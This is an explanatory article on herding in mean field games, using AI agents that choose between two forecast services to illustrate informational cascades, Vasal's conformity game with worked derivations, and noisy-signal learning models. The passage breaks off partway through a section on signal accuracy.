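# Herding in mean field games as a model of AI agents that follow the majority

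## What herding is, and what the model assumes about the agents

Herding is behaviour in which a choice no longer depends on what the chooser privately prefers or knows. Economists began building formal models of herding among investors, diners and buyers of new technology in the early 1990s. AI agents, meaning language models that act by calling software tools, could also herd, because many of them choose among the same options and some can see what the others chose. Vasal showed in *Social herding in mean field games* (2023) that far-sighted players who gain from agreeing can all end up choosing the same product, whatever each of them prefers. How well this result describes AI agents depends on how closely they resemble the players in the model.

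Suppose that several thousand deployed agents each need a weather forecast every hour, and that two services, A and B, can supply it. Agents often find such services in registries, which are public directories where providers write their own listings. An agent reads the listings and calls one service, as *Advertising to Agents* (2026) describes. Suppose each listing also shows how many agents called the service in the previous hour. Similar figures already exist. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) found download statistics for 3,854 of 19,388 servers that supply tools to agents, although a download records an installation, not a call. Service A is better for users in some places and B is better for users in others, and no agent can tell which service is better for another agent's user. If the listings show that 80% of the agents called A in the previous hour, an agent that would do better with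 B has to decide whether that is a reason to switch to A.

### Games with a very large number of players

In economics, a game is a situation in which several players choose actions and each player's payoff can depend on what the others choose. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. A strategy is a rule that specifies an action for any information the player might have. The players are in equilibrium when none of them could raise their own payoff by changing their strategy while the others keep theirs.

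In the forecast example, an agent's private type is its preference between A and B, which the others do not see. The aggregate is the share of the population choosing each action, and μ is the share choosing A. The quantity m = 2μ − 1 is often more convenient. It runs from −1 (everyone chooses B) through 0 (an even split) to 1 (everyone chooses A), so a counter at 80% for A gives m = 0.6.

Agents that always take the action matching their type are type-following. Under herding, actions no longer depend on types. If all the agents happen to prefer A and call A for that reason, they act alike but aren't herding, since an agent whose type changed to B would change service. Herding can also occur when actions differ. In their review *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out that a long run of adopters may lower the payoff from adopting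 so far that the next player rejects, whatever that player privately knows.

A game has strategic complementarity when a player gains more by switching from action B to action A if many others choose A than if few do. *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities* (Adlakha and Johari, 2010) states this condition formally. If more players choosing A raised the payoffs from both actions equally, there would be no complementarity. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) gives the example of email, which is worth using if everyone else uses it. Strategic substitutes are the opposite case, such as a road that gets slower with every driver who takes it.

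Players who act repeatedly also weigh later payoffs against present ones, using a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. They multiply a payoff t rounds ahead by δ^t. At δ = 0.9, a payoff ten rounds ahead counts for about 35% of its full value, and a payoff of 1 in every round forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A player with δ = 0 cares only about the current round.

In an exact equilibrium of a game with thousands of players, each player's strategy would have to respond to the situation of every other player. Adlakha and Johari object that nobody can compute such strategies and that it is hard to believe real players follow them. A mean field game avoids these problems by letting the number of players grow without limit. A single player then has no effect on the aggregate, random fluctuations among the others average out, and each player responds only to the distribution of everyone's choices.

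Given a guess about the aggregate, each type has a best strategy, and those strategies together produce an aggregate. If it equals the guess, the strategies and the aggregate form a mean field equilibrium. For example, if agents that expect 80% on A would put 95% there, 80% is not an equilibrium. In a finite population, the most that any agent could gain by tracking all the others individually shrinks to zero as the number of agents grows, provided that payoffs are bounded and that payoffs and transitions change smoothly with the aggregate. This result describes a limit and does not give a minimum number of agents.

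### Four reasons for acting alike

The 80% on the counter can matter to an agent for quite different reasons, and agents can also reach 80% in one way that doesn't involve a counter.

Agents may gain from agreeing, perhaps because the busier service gets more maintenance or because agents that rely on the same forecast can share work. Language models do respond to such a gain. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Some had only to give a valid answer, while others would earn a reward only if a second player gave the same one. The reward raised agreement between two copies of one model from 58% to 72% on average, and agreement between people from 14% to 31%. Three of the 16 models, however, agreed less often with the reward than without it. Neither player could see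 the other's answer, so they had to guess.

Others' choices may carry information. In this case, an agent takes the fact that 80% of the others chose A as a sign that A forecasts better, though matching them brings no benefit in itself. Herding that arises this way is an informational cascade.

An agent may also copy by rule. Such a copier calls whichever service has the majority, whether its share is 51% or 99%, and never weighs the payoffs. Models of this kind are older than the cascade literature. Bikhchandani and colleagues trace them to sociology and anthropology, where researchers assumed rules for how people update their opinions without deriving them from people's goals.

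Finally, the agents may share a model and so would have agreed without seeing each other's choices, as the 58% agreement without any reward suggests. Tool choice shows the same pattern. *BiasBusters* (2025) offered six language models several interchangeable services, and for geocoding, which turns addresses into coordinates, every model sent most of its calls to a single service. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call this kind of agreement "spurious" herding. By their test, an investor herds only if knowing what others did reverses the decision she would otherwise have made. The test is needed because a model that picks A for every user, whatever the user needs, meets the bare definition of herding even if the agents don't influence each other.

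An experimenter could distinguish these reasons by changing the forecast example. If the counter were hidden, agents that agree because they share a model would still agree, but copiers would have nothing to copy. If the counter were visible but agreeing brought no gain, agents that had agreed for the payoff would go back to following their own types, while copiers would keep copying. If every agent were told which service is more accurate, those that had used the count as evidence would no longer need it. Bikhchandani and Sharma thought that market data might never allow these reasons to be separated, because many things affect an investment decision at once. The prospects are better with AI agents, because an experimenter can rerun the same agent with one thing changed.

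### A cascade with signals that are right 70% of the time

Two papers independently introduced the cascade model in 1992. One of them, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, explains it with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people arrive one after another, and everybody knows there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private signal about which is better, and can see where earlier arrivals went but not their signals. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first.

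Banerjee gives no accuracy for the signals, so this example assumes they are right 70% of the time. The first diner has a signal for A, puts the chance that A is better at 71%, and goes there. The second has a signal for B, which exactly cancels the first diner's signal. The chance that A is better returns to the original 51%, so the second diner also goes to A. Since the second diner would have chosen A with either signal, the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the second. All hundred eat at A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better. If B is better, this herd forms whenever the first diner's signal is wrong, which happens 30% of the time.

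*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) starts from even odds and lets an indifferent player toss a coin. This version fits the forecast services if one of the two is more accurate for everybody, so that each agent's private information is evidence about quality instead of a preference. In this version, the agents choose one at a time, once each.

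The first agent follows its signal. The second does too if its signal agrees with the first agent's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. Suppose both call A and the third agent has a signal for B. Its signal cancels the first agent's, which leaves only the second agent's choice as evidence. If A is better, the second agent would have called A with probability 0.85, which is 0.7 for a correct signal plus half of the remaining 0.3 for the coin. If B is better, that probability is 0.3 plus half of 0.7, or 0.65. The third agent therefore believes in A with probability 0.85/(0.85 + 0.65), about 57%, and calls A against its own signal. Every later agent with a signal for B makes the same calculation and also calls A.

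For signals of accuracy p, the chance that the cascade settles on the better option is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

At p = 0.7 this comes to about 75%, so about one cascade in four is wrong. An agent that ignored everybody else would be right 70% of the time, so seeing the earlier choices adds only about five percentage points. The herd also forms quickly. The chance that ten agents choose without starting a cascade is 0.21 to the fifth power, or 0.04%. If the agents could see one another's signals as well as their choices, they would in the long run settle on the better service.

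Language models do not follow this arithmetic exactly. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models a private signal and the verdicts of one to three advisers, then estimated how much weight they gave each piece of evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, prescribes a weight of 1. In an investment task where every source was right 70% of the time, the models gave their own signal a weight of 0.85 and each adviser about 0.71. People in laboratory experiments lean the same way, following their own information more often than is optimal, according to a meta-study summarised in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026). Even so, two advisers who agree outweigh the model's own signal by 1.42 to 0.85, which is enough for a cascade to begin. In a legal task with 55% accuracy, the advisers' weight rose to about 1.55, against 0.81 for the model's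 own signal. Each level of accuracy was tested on a different subject, so the subject may explain part of the change.

A cascade can settle on the wrong option because one service forecasts better, whether or not any agent calls it. When the payoff comes from agreement and neither option is better in itself, there is no wrong option. Two players who win a prize for naming the same side of a coin do equally well with heads or tails. Payoffs of this kind can also drive out a better option, and Bikhchandani and colleagues mention the Beta video system as an example. In Vasal's game, however, neither product has any quality of its own, and the two differ only in who prefers them and who uses them. A population that has settled on B has therefore not overlooked any merit of A. Players whose private type is A may still be worse off than they would be if the population had settled on A, and if they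 are the majority, that outcome would suit more of the population.

The two kinds of herd also break differently. When the cascade above begins, the choices so far give A a 75% probability of being right, and this stays at 75% however many agents join, because their choices add no evidence. If a single test in favour of B is then published, the probability falls to 57%, even if the test is only 70% reliable. The next agent with a signal for B then calls B, and the cascade ends. A herd that rests on complementary payoffs gets harder to break as it grows, because each new member increases what an agent would lose by leaving, though the counter would show the same reading for both kinds of herd.

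### What has to hold before the result applies

In 1992, Banerjee knew of no formal model that derived herding from complementary payoffs, though the idea was familiar. Vasal's model does so under five assumptions about the agents. Each later case, from language models that state opinions to drivers on a road network, is judged by how many of these assumptions it meets.

1. The agents choose from a common set of actions. A majority for A means something only if the others could have chosen A too.
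2. Payoffs rise with agreement. An agent must gain from being on the side of the many, which rules out reading the count purely as evidence and rules out copying by rule.
3. The aggregate is visible to everybody. Vasal's players in fact see more than a usage counter could show, since they know how preferences are distributed in the population as well as how people acted.
4. Private types vary. If all the agents want A anyway, their agreement on A needs no further explanation.
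5. The players look ahead and value later rounds as well as the present one.

The fifth condition changes the problem because players in the 1992 models act only once and so have no future to plan for. If such players had a longer horizon, some of the cascades might disappear. *Do Informational Cascades Happen with Non-myopic Agents?* (2019) found equilibria in which forward-looking players reveal what they know, alongside others in which they still cascade. In a mean field game, no player can sway the crowd by setting an example, because one player's choice does not affect the aggregate. Forward-looking players instead forecast where the aggregate is heading. They also allow for their own future tastes, since in Vasal's game the product a player uses today affects which one that player will prefer tomorrow.

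## The two-technology game in which everyone ends up choosing the same product

Each player in Vasal's game wants a product that suits their own taste and that most of the others use. When these two aims conflict, a far-sighted player has to choose between them, knowing that everyone else faces the same problem. A check by hand confirms Vasal's finding that the whole population can settle on one product, but it also shows that the same players with the same payoffs can often keep following their own tastes.

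### Rewards and changing preferences

The game has infinitely many players and two technologies, A and B. In each round every player has a private type x, which is 1 for a player who prefers A and −1 for a player who prefers B. All the players then choose at the same moment, and a player's action a is 1 for A or −1 for B. The reward for the round is

R = αxa + (1 − α)am.

The first term is α if the player's choice matches their type and −α if it does not. The second term is positive for the product the majority uses and negative for the other, and it grows with the size of the majority.

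In the forecast example, 80% of the agents call service A, so m = 0.6. At α = 0.3, an agent that prefers B gets 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.12 from calling B and +0.12 from calling A. If it cares only about the current round, it calls A. At α = 0.4, the same agent gets +0.04 from B and −0.04 from A, so it stays with B. In general, an agent that cares only about the current round joins the majority when the size of m exceeds α/(1 − α).

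Preferences also change between rounds. A player whose choice matched their type switches type with probability p1, and one whose choice didn't match switches with a larger probability p2, which is still below one half. With Vasal's values of 0.1 and 0.3, a player who prefers A has a 10% chance of preferring B in the next round after using A, and a 30% chance after using B. Using a product therefore makes a player more likely to prefer it later. A player's choice today affects their own future only in this way, since no single player can change the aggregate.

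### How the equilibrium is computed

Every player sees the exact distribution of types in the population, without the noise a real counter might add. Players choose simultaneously, so they can't see the current round's m before choosing. They work it out from the distribution of types and the strategy they expect the others to follow.

Two equations describe the population. The forward equation calculates the next round's distribution of types from the present distribution and the strategy in use. If 60% of the players prefer A and everyone follows their type, then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% will prefer A in the next round. The backward equation starts from the value of being each type in the next round, discounts it by δ, adds the present reward, and selects the action with the higher total.

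The two equations have to be solved together, because the best strategy depends on how the population changes, which in turn depends on the strategy. Vasal looks for a strategy that, if everyone uses it, gives each type its best action given the resulting distribution of types. This has to hold for every possible current distribution, and Vasal considers only strategies that depend on that distribution and the player's own type.

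### The reported thresholds

For δ = 0.9, p1 = 0.1 and p2 = 0.3, Vasal reports that players ignore their types and all choose the same product when α is at most 0.16, and that they do not herd when α is above 0.58. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting point. At α = 0.2, players herd on B if few of them prefer A at the start, herd on A if many do, and follow their types if the split is fairly even.

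Vasal computed these thresholds only for this one setting of δ, p1 and p2, and did not prove a general theorem about them. However, the game is simple enough to derive exact conditions for the two most important kinds of play. The derivations in the next two parts are this reference's own.

### When everyone choosing B is an equilibrium

Suppose that everyone chooses B in every round, so that m = −1. A player who prefers B earns α + (1 − α) = 1 per round, and a player who prefers A earns −α + (1 − α) = 1 − 2α. Let D be the difference between the total discounted rewards of these two players. The present round contributes 2α to it. In the next round, the player who prefers B now will still do so with probability 1 − p1, and the player who prefers A now will have come round to B with probability p2. These probabilities differ by 1 − p1 − p2, so

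D = 2α + δ(1 − p1 − p2)D, which gives D = 2α/(1 − δ(1 − p1 − p2)).

With Vasal's numbers the denominator is 0.46 and D is about 4.35α.

The player most tempted to leave the herd is one who prefers A. If this player uses A for one round, the reward changes from 1 − 2α to α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1, so leaving costs 2 − 4α. Leaving also lowers the chance of preferring B in the next round from p2 to p1, and while everyone else uses B, that is a loss of δ(p2 − p1)D. The player stays in the herd if

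2 − 4α + δ(p2 − p1)D ≥ 0.

Substituting for D, and writing κ for δ(p2 − p1)/(1 − δ(1 − p1 − p2)), gives 2 − 4α + 2ακ ≥ 0, or

α ≤ 1/(2 − κ).

Here κ = 0.18/0.46, about 0.391, and the limit on α is about 0.62. A player who already prefers B loses on both counts by leaving. It is enough to check one-round departures from the herd, because in a discounted game with bounded rewards, a player who can't gain from any one-round departure can't gain from a series of them either.

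This condition does not depend on the starting distribution of types. Even if 99% of the players prefer A, everyone choosing B is an equilibrium for any α up to 0.62. By symmetry, everyone choosing A is also an equilibrium over the same range.

### When following one's own type is an equilibrium

If everyone follows their type instead, m is the share of players who prefer A minus the share who prefer B. Each player changes type with probability p1 in each round, so m is multiplied by s = 1 − 2p1, here 0.8, and the population moves towards an even split.

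Suppose A is ahead, so m is positive. A player who prefers A earns α + (1 − α)m and one who prefers B earns α − (1 − α)m. Let E(m) be the advantage of preferring A, over all rounds. It consists of 2(1 − α)m now, plus δs times the advantage in the next round, when m will have shrunk to sm:

E(m) = 2(1 − α)m + δsE(sm), which gives E(m) = 2(1 − α)m/(1 − δs²).

This time the tempted player is one who prefers B. Using A for a round changes the reward by 2(1 − α)m − 2α. It also raises the chance of preferring A in the next round from p1 to p2, which is worth δ(p2 − p1)E(sm). Following one's type is best if these two amounts add up to no more than zero, which means

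α/(1 − α) ≥ m(1 + δ(p2 − p1)s/(1 − δs²)).

With Vasal's numbers, the bracket equals 1 + 0.144/0.424, or about 1.34. The condition is hardest to meet when m = 1, where α must be at least 0.573. Above that value, type-following is an equilibrium from every starting point. This threshold is close to 0.58, the value at which Vasal's computed herds disappear.

The table gives both limits for other discount factors, with p1 and p2 unchanged.

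| Discount factor δ | Highest α at which everyone choosing B is an equilibrium | Lowest α at which type-following is an equilibrium from every start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.538 | 0.528 |
| 0.9 | 0.622 | 0.573 |
| 0.99 | 0.661 | 0.589 |

Patience favors herding in both columns. A player whose preference differs from the majority's has a reason beyond the present reward to use the majority's product, because using it makes them more likely to like it in later rounds.

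### Herding is possible but not forced

Between 0.573 and 0.622, herding and type-following are both equilibria from every starting point, so herding is still possible above Vasal's limit of 0.58. The equation Vasal solves has several solutions in this range, and the computation probably returned the one without a herd.

When α is below 0.573, type-following is still an equilibrium if the initial split is even enough. At α = 0.2, the absolute value of m can be at most 0.25/1.34, or about 0.19, so type-following is an equilibrium when between 41% and 59% of the players prefer A. Vasal gives a wider band, from 33% to 66%, but near its edges even a player who ignores the future does better by not following their type. If 35% prefer A and everyone follows their type, m is −0.3, and a player who prefers A gets 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.04 from A and +0.04 from B.

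At α = 0.1 the band runs from about 46% to 54%. It narrows smoothly as α falls and closes only at α = 0, so the threshold at 0.16 does not appear in the exact conditions. At an even split m is zero, and type-following is an equilibrium for any positive α. Vasal assumes an even split at the start and concludes that herding occurs with probability 1 at α = 0.1. This is true of the equilibrium Vasal presents, but the same game, from the same start, has another equilibrium in which no one ever herds.

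The herd at α = 0.1 is also complete in the first round, because the strategy is for every player to choose B regardless of their type or the state of the population. This differs from a cascade, in which some early choices lead later players to choose the same way. Here the players all expect B from the start, and nothing in the game explains why they do not all expect A.

They could even expect the population to alternate between the two products. Suppose that everyone chooses A when at most half of the population prefers A, and B otherwise. From an even split, a round on A raises the share that prefers A to 60%, the next round, on B, lowers it to 46%, and the alternation continues. The same method shows that choosing the same product as everyone else is best for any α up to about 0.47. Since the rule depends only on the distribution of types, it is an equilibrium of the kind that Vasal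 looks for. In the related model in *Climb on the Bandwagon* (2018), conformist agents who maximise their lifetime payoffs reach consensus under some parameters and oscillate for ever under others.

### Misprints in the published solution

Equations 15 and 16, two of the formulas for α = 0.2, appear to contain errors. Under the printed formulas, players who prefer B switch to A once more than 33% of the population prefers A, while players who prefer A switch to it only above 66%. Between those points, everybody would use the product they like less. This cannot be an equilibrium, because at an even split, where there is no majority to join, a player could immediately gain 2α by switching products. The switch points make sense if the two types are exchanged.

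Equation 20 gives the long-run share of players who prefer A as 0.33 when the population herds on B and 0.66 when it herds on A. These limits should be 0.25 and 0.75, whatever the value of α. Under a herd on B, 10% of the players who prefer B switch to preferring A each round, and 30% of those who prefer A switch to preferring B. The two flows balance when 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 25% of players prefer A. Vasal does give 0.25 for α = 0.1.

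### Who gains from the herd

In a herd on B, three quarters of the players eventually prefer B and earn 1 per round, while the other quarter earn 1 − 2α, so the average reward is 1 − α/2. Under type-following, the population approaches an even split, the majority term vanishes, and the average reward is α. At α = 0.2, the average is 0.9 in the herd and 0.2 under type-following. The herd has the higher average for every α below 2/3, which includes every α at which herding is an equilibrium. Because types keep changing, each player in the herd spends about a quarter of the rounds, over a long enough time, using a product they do not prefer, but still does better than under type-following.

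This makes the herd much less worrying than a cascade that settles on the inferior forecast service, provided that payoffs do rise with agreement. If a designer wrongly assumed that they did, and each agent would be better off with the service that suited it, the same uniform behaviour would be a loss.

Herding also changes what the players prefer. If half of them prefer A when the herd on B begins, 40% still do after one round and about 27% after five. In the model, most of the large majority who then prefer B do so because they have been using it. An observer who surveyed the population at that point might conclude that people use B because they like it.

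### Agents that do not change with use

Calling service A does not change a language-model agent that has fixed weights (the numbers set in training) and no memory between tasks. Its user's needs may change from hour to hour, but not because of the service it called. For such an agent p1 = p2, a case that Vasal's assumptions exclude. Setting p1 = p2 makes κ zero, and both thresholds in the table become 1/2 at every discount factor.

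The last of the five conditions listed earlier, that players look ahead, makes no difference to these agents because an agent's choice affects neither its own later preferences nor the aggregate. An agent that saves notes about which services worked is closer to Vasal's players, if a successful call makes it favour the same service next time. Vasal's result for far-sighted players is most relevant to such agents.

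With p1 = p2, we can also consider agents that do not know the equilibrium and simply react to the counter. Adlakha and Johari study a learning process of this sort, in which every player in each round observes the current state of the population, assumes it will not change, and chooses the best response. Their class of games with complementarities has a largest and a smallest equilibrium among those in which a higher state never leads to a lower action. Learning that starts with everyone in the highest state moves steadily down to the largest of these equilibria, and learning that starts with everyone in the lowest state moves up to the smallest, given some continuity assumptions. Adlakha and Johari argue that, in a large system, this is a more plausible assumption than that each player predicts how all the others will learn.

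Their theorems do not cover Vasal's game as written. They require that a higher type never lowers the payoff, but a player who prefers A gets less from using B than a player who prefers B does. We can still trace the process directly. Suppose that α is 0.3, that 60% of the agents permanently prefer A and the rest prefer B, and that each agent reacts to the previous hour's counter. The critical value α/(1 − α) is 0.43. If the agents begin by following their types, the counter shows m = 0.2, which is below the critical value, so nobody switches.

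A single interruption can move a population from type-following to a herd on the product that fewer of its members prefer. Suppose that service A is out of order for one hour. All the agents call B, and the counter shows m = −1. When A returns, even the agents that prefer it do better with B as long as the others stay, because 0.3 is less than 1/2. All the agents therefore stay on B, and the 60% who prefer A get a payoff of 0.4 an hour, compared with 1 in a herd on A. Agents do not change type, so the same 60% lose out every hour.

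### Which equilibrium a finite population reaches

An infinite population has no random fluctuations, so the model makes type-following look more stable than it is in a finite group. Suppose 100 agents at α = 0.1 are each equally likely to prefer A or B at any time, and again react to the last counter reading. They keep following their types while between 45 and 55 of them call A. Chance alone puts the number outside that range in about 27% of rounds, and a lasting herd then starts in the next round. With 10,000 agents the range is 4,445 to 5,555, about eleven standard deviations either side of the middle, so chance practically never starts a herd. At α = 0.4 the same is true even of 100 agents, because about 84 of them would have to make the same choice. The mean field result is therefore a better guide to thousands of agents than to dozens, and how much better depends on α.

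The herds do not depend on a large number of players. If each player's reward counts only the other players' choices, the derivation for everyone choosing B holds for two players as well as for infinitely many.

Mathematicians have closely studied the general relation between finite games and mean field games. *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* (2026) explains that every mean field equilibrium is approximately an equilibrium of a large finite game, but some are not the limit of any exact finite equilibria, and a real population may then behave quite differently. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* (2025) gives examples of the reverse, in which finite equilibria do not converge to any mean field equilibrium.

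*Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit* (Nutz, San Martin and Tan, 2019) uses a model of bank runs to show which equilibria are suspect. Each depositor earns interest until withdrawing, but loses everything if the bank fails first. Depositors have private signals of the danger, and each withdrawal makes staying less attractive to the rest, so the game has strategic complementarity. It can have several mean field equilibria, which differ in the share of depositors who have withdrawn by a given date.

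Nutz and colleagues prove that some of these equilibria are limits of finite-player equilibria and that others are not. Roughly, an equilibrium fails to be a limit when one additional withdrawal would cause more than one further depositor to leave, so that any small disturbance grows. Borderline equilibria may or may not be limits. Type-following at an even split in Vasal's game is not fragile in this way, because a small majority changes nobody's choice. Choices change only if a disturbance is large enough to push the split outside the band.

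When players change product gradually, more is known about which equilibrium is selected. In *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games*, Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018) studied players who are each in one of two states and choose how fast to switch, with a larger penalty for faster switching. Players have no private types, and those in the majority at a final date are rewarded. If that date is far enough away, the mean field game has exactly three solutions, while the game with N players has one symmetric equilibrium. As N grows, this equilibrium approaches the solution in which the side that was ahead at the start stays ahead. Cecchin and colleagues proved this for every start except an exactly even split, where they expect each side to win half the time.

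Random switching can leave the game with only one solution. Bayraktar and Zhang (2019), in *On non-uniqueness in mean field games*, rewarded players for being with the majority throughout the game and added a background rate at which everyone switches involuntarily. The game can have several solutions only if that rate is below 1/2, in the units of their model, and the number of solutions then grows without limit as the game gets longer. With no involuntary switching, the game with finitely many players again selects one solution, in which players follow the majority.

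*Polarization and coherence in mean field games* (Dai Pra, Sartori and Tolotti, 2021) studies the game most similar to Vasal's. It adds private types to the model with gradual switching, with half the players permanently preferring one state and half the other. The final reward weighs agreement with the majority against agreement with one's type, as Vasal's does, and the paper's measure of stubbornness is the same as the ratio α/(1 − α). The mean field game has one, three or five equilibria, depending on stubbornness, the starting majority and the time available, but the game with N players always has exactly one.

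Dai Pra and colleagues could not prove which equilibrium the finite game approaches, so they simulated populations of 30 and 60 players. The side that was ahead at the start stayed ahead in every experiment. The size of the final majority was very sensitive to α. In one experiment with 60 players, about 55% started on A. On average, 90% finished on A at α ≈ 0.31 and 52% at α ≈ 0.33. The corresponding mean field equilibria were 91% and 53%, which is close for so small a group.

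The outcome did not always have the lowest total cost for the population. With moderately stubborn players and a starting majority of about 62%, a large majority formed over a medium length of time. With more time, the players went back to a nearly even split, although the large majority would have had a lower total cost. In the simulations, the outcome was always the one with the lowest cost for the players whose types opposed the initial majority. Dai Pra and colleagues therefore conjecture that the initial majority determines which side wins and that these players determine by how much, but they do not have a proof.

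In Vasal's game, both herds remain possible at every population size, so even a large population can end up with either product. Timing probably explains the difference from games with gradual switching. Vasal's players all choose afresh at the same moment and can jump together to either product, while players who switch gradually see the others move and can respond on the way. AI agents that call a service each hour and can switch freely resemble Vasal's players. Agents that must rewrite their software to change provider are more like the gradual switchers, and for them an early lead is the best predictor of the final majority. The strength of the interaction matters in both settings. Dianetti, Federico and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple equilibria in mean-field game models for large oligopolies with strategic complementarities*, use numerical methods to study how it produces multiple equilibria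 among firms that affect one another through prices.

### Patience when others' choices are evidence

Patience makes Vasal's herds easier to sustain, but it can make herds harder to sustain when players copy because others' choices carry information. In *Do Informational Cascades Happen with Non-myopic Agents?*, a product is worth 1 to each buyer if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and each player has a private signal about which it is. Players get turns at random. On each turn a player may buy, which ends their part in the game, or wait. Players get no reward for agreement itself. Waiting lets a player see what others do, but a good product is worth less to them the later they buy it.

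The results depend on whether the number of players or δ grows. If the number of players is fixed and δ is close enough to 1, there is an equilibrium in which players herd into buying a bad product only after at least half of them have revealed their signals. At δ = 1, there is an equilibrium in which they never herd into buying a bad product. Patient players wait for more evidence before they buy against their own signals, so they keep revealing information. Even in the δ = 1 equilibrium, however, there is some chance that players wrongly give up on a good product.

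If δ is instead fixed below 1 and the number of players grows, a cascade becomes practically certain. Very few players reveal their signals before it begins. For example, their number is almost certain to stay below the logarithm of the population. At every discount factor, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone acts as an impatient player would, because waiting brings no information if the others aren't revealing any.

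Foresight also fails to prevent cascades in *Herding with Collective Preferences* (Ali and Kartik, 2011), where players choose in sequence and care about whether the others choose correctly, as voters in a primary election might. An early player then has a reason to go against the apparent favourite, so that later players keep revealing what they know. But in one equilibrium everyone acts as if only their own choice mattered, and a herd forms as usual. The model excludes payoffs that reward conformity, so the herd, unlike Vasal's, arises only from what players infer from earlier choices.

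Looking ahead is unlikely to prevent either kind of herding among thousands of agents with a discount factor of 0.9. It gives Vasal's players another reason to stay with the majority, and in the informational game it is too weak an incentive to keep so many agents revealing what they know.

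## The same kind of game when players get only a noisy signal of what others do

Players in Vasal's game know exactly how preferences are distributed, so they can work out what everyone is about to do. An agent choosing a forecast service may know only that service A is listed as "busy" on a status page, which may be wrong. *Bayesian Observational Learning in Mean-Field Games with Imperfect Observations* (Poojary and Berry, 2023) studies a game with this kind of signal. Its players can permanently stop learning about one another, and a more accurate signal sometimes leaves all of them worse off.

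### Matchers and avoiders

Infinitely many players choose between services A and B in every round, and they have no inherent preference for either. Each player's private type is now either matcher or avoider, and it never changes. Matchers want the service that most others use, perhaps because it gets more maintenance, while avoiders want the other one, perhaps because it responds faster. A matcher earns m from choosing A and −m from choosing B, and an avoider earns the reverse.

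The players do not know what share of them are matchers. In Poojary and Berry's numerical example, the share is either p1 = 0.8 or p0 = 0.4, and every player starts out believing there is an 85% chance that it is 0.8. (Here p1 and p0 are not the switching probabilities of the previous game.) After each round, all the players see the same signal. A correct signal is high if at least half of them chose A and low otherwise, and the signal is correct with probability u, which is between 0.5 and 1.

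The players never see m or their own rewards. If they saw their rewards, they could usually tell after one round which share was the true one. *Mean field games with incomplete information* (2022) includes a model that also hides rewards, and explains that players who saw them would have to revise their beliefs. Hiding rewards is a strong assumption for AI agents, since many of them can measure how well a service performed.

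Games that mix matchers and avoiders may have no stable outcome. With one of each, whichever player is losing always wants to switch. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021) shows that matchers on a network can all keep to one action if each has enough links to other matchers. *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* (2022) adds imitators and gives an example in which the number of cooperators fluctuates forever between 25 and 32.

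In Poojary and Berry's game, players' choices depend on how many matchers they expect. Suppose matchers choose A and avoiders choose B, which we call the split by type. If 80% of players are matchers, m is 0.6 and everyone earns 0.6, the matchers for being in the majority and the avoiders for being outside it. If only 40% are matchers, m is −0.2 and everyone loses 0.2. Players initially give the 80% case a probability of 0.85 and the 40% case a probability of 0.15, so the expected share on A is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 74%. Each player therefore expects to earn 0.48 and has no reason to switch.

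Let d be the probability that players assign to the 80% case. The expected share on A falls to one half when 0.8d + 0.4(1 − d) = 0.5, which gives d = 0.25. If d is lower than this, a matcher expects A to be the minority choice and would leave it. Swapping the two services does not give an equilibrium either, because matchers would then expect to be in the minority on B. The only remaining equilibria have an expected share of exactly one half, and in these every player expects to earn zero.

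Poojary and Berry assume that at this point every player tosses a fair coin. This is herding because actions no longer depend on types, even though half the population is on each service. Everyone choosing the same service could not be an equilibrium, since every avoider would leave.

### Why players only need to consider the present round

As with the agents whose preferences do not change with use, a player's choice affects neither the aggregate nor the player's own later type. It cannot change later beliefs either, because the shared signal depends only on the aggregate. The player's best action is therefore the one with the higher expected reward in the current round. Poojary and Berry prove that playing an equilibrium of the one-round game at each belief is also an equilibrium of the infinite game.

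The discount factor, 0.95 in their example, therefore affects how much the rewards add up to but not what anyone does.

### How learning stops

The players' beliefs are easiest to follow as odds, which start at 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67 to 1 in favour of the 80% case. During the split by type, a high signal multiplies the odds by u/(1 − u) and a low signal divides them by the same number. If u = 0.9, this number is 9, so one low signal takes d from 85% to 39%, and a second takes it to about 7%, which is below the threshold. A high signal exactly cancels a low one, so only the difference between the numbers of high and low signals matters.

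At the threshold the odds are 0.25/0.75, or one to three. A single low signal is enough to cross the threshold if u/(1 − u) is greater than 5.67 × 3 = 17, so u must be above 17/18, about 0.944.

Once every player chooses by tossing a coin, half of them choose A whether 80% or 40% of them are matchers. The next signal is then equally likely to be high in both cases, so it cannot change anyone's belief. The players therefore toss coins again in the next round, and the herd lasts forever.

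If only 40% are matchers, herding helps players, who earn zero instead of losing 0.2 a round. If 80% are matchers, herding lowers each player's earnings by 0.6 a round, and players never observe anything that would reveal the mistake. *The microstructure of information through mean field learning interaction* (2026) also builds a game in which collective behaviour alters the signal players learn from.

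### Why a slightly better signal can lower the reward

At δ = 0.95, a payoff of 1 in every round adds up to a discounted total of 20. If someone told the players the true share at the start, they would split by type in the 80% case and toss coins in the other, and their expected total would be 0.85 × 0.6 × 20 = 10.2. If the signal were useless, they would keep their initial belief and split by type forever, and their expected total would be 0.48 × 20 = 9.6.

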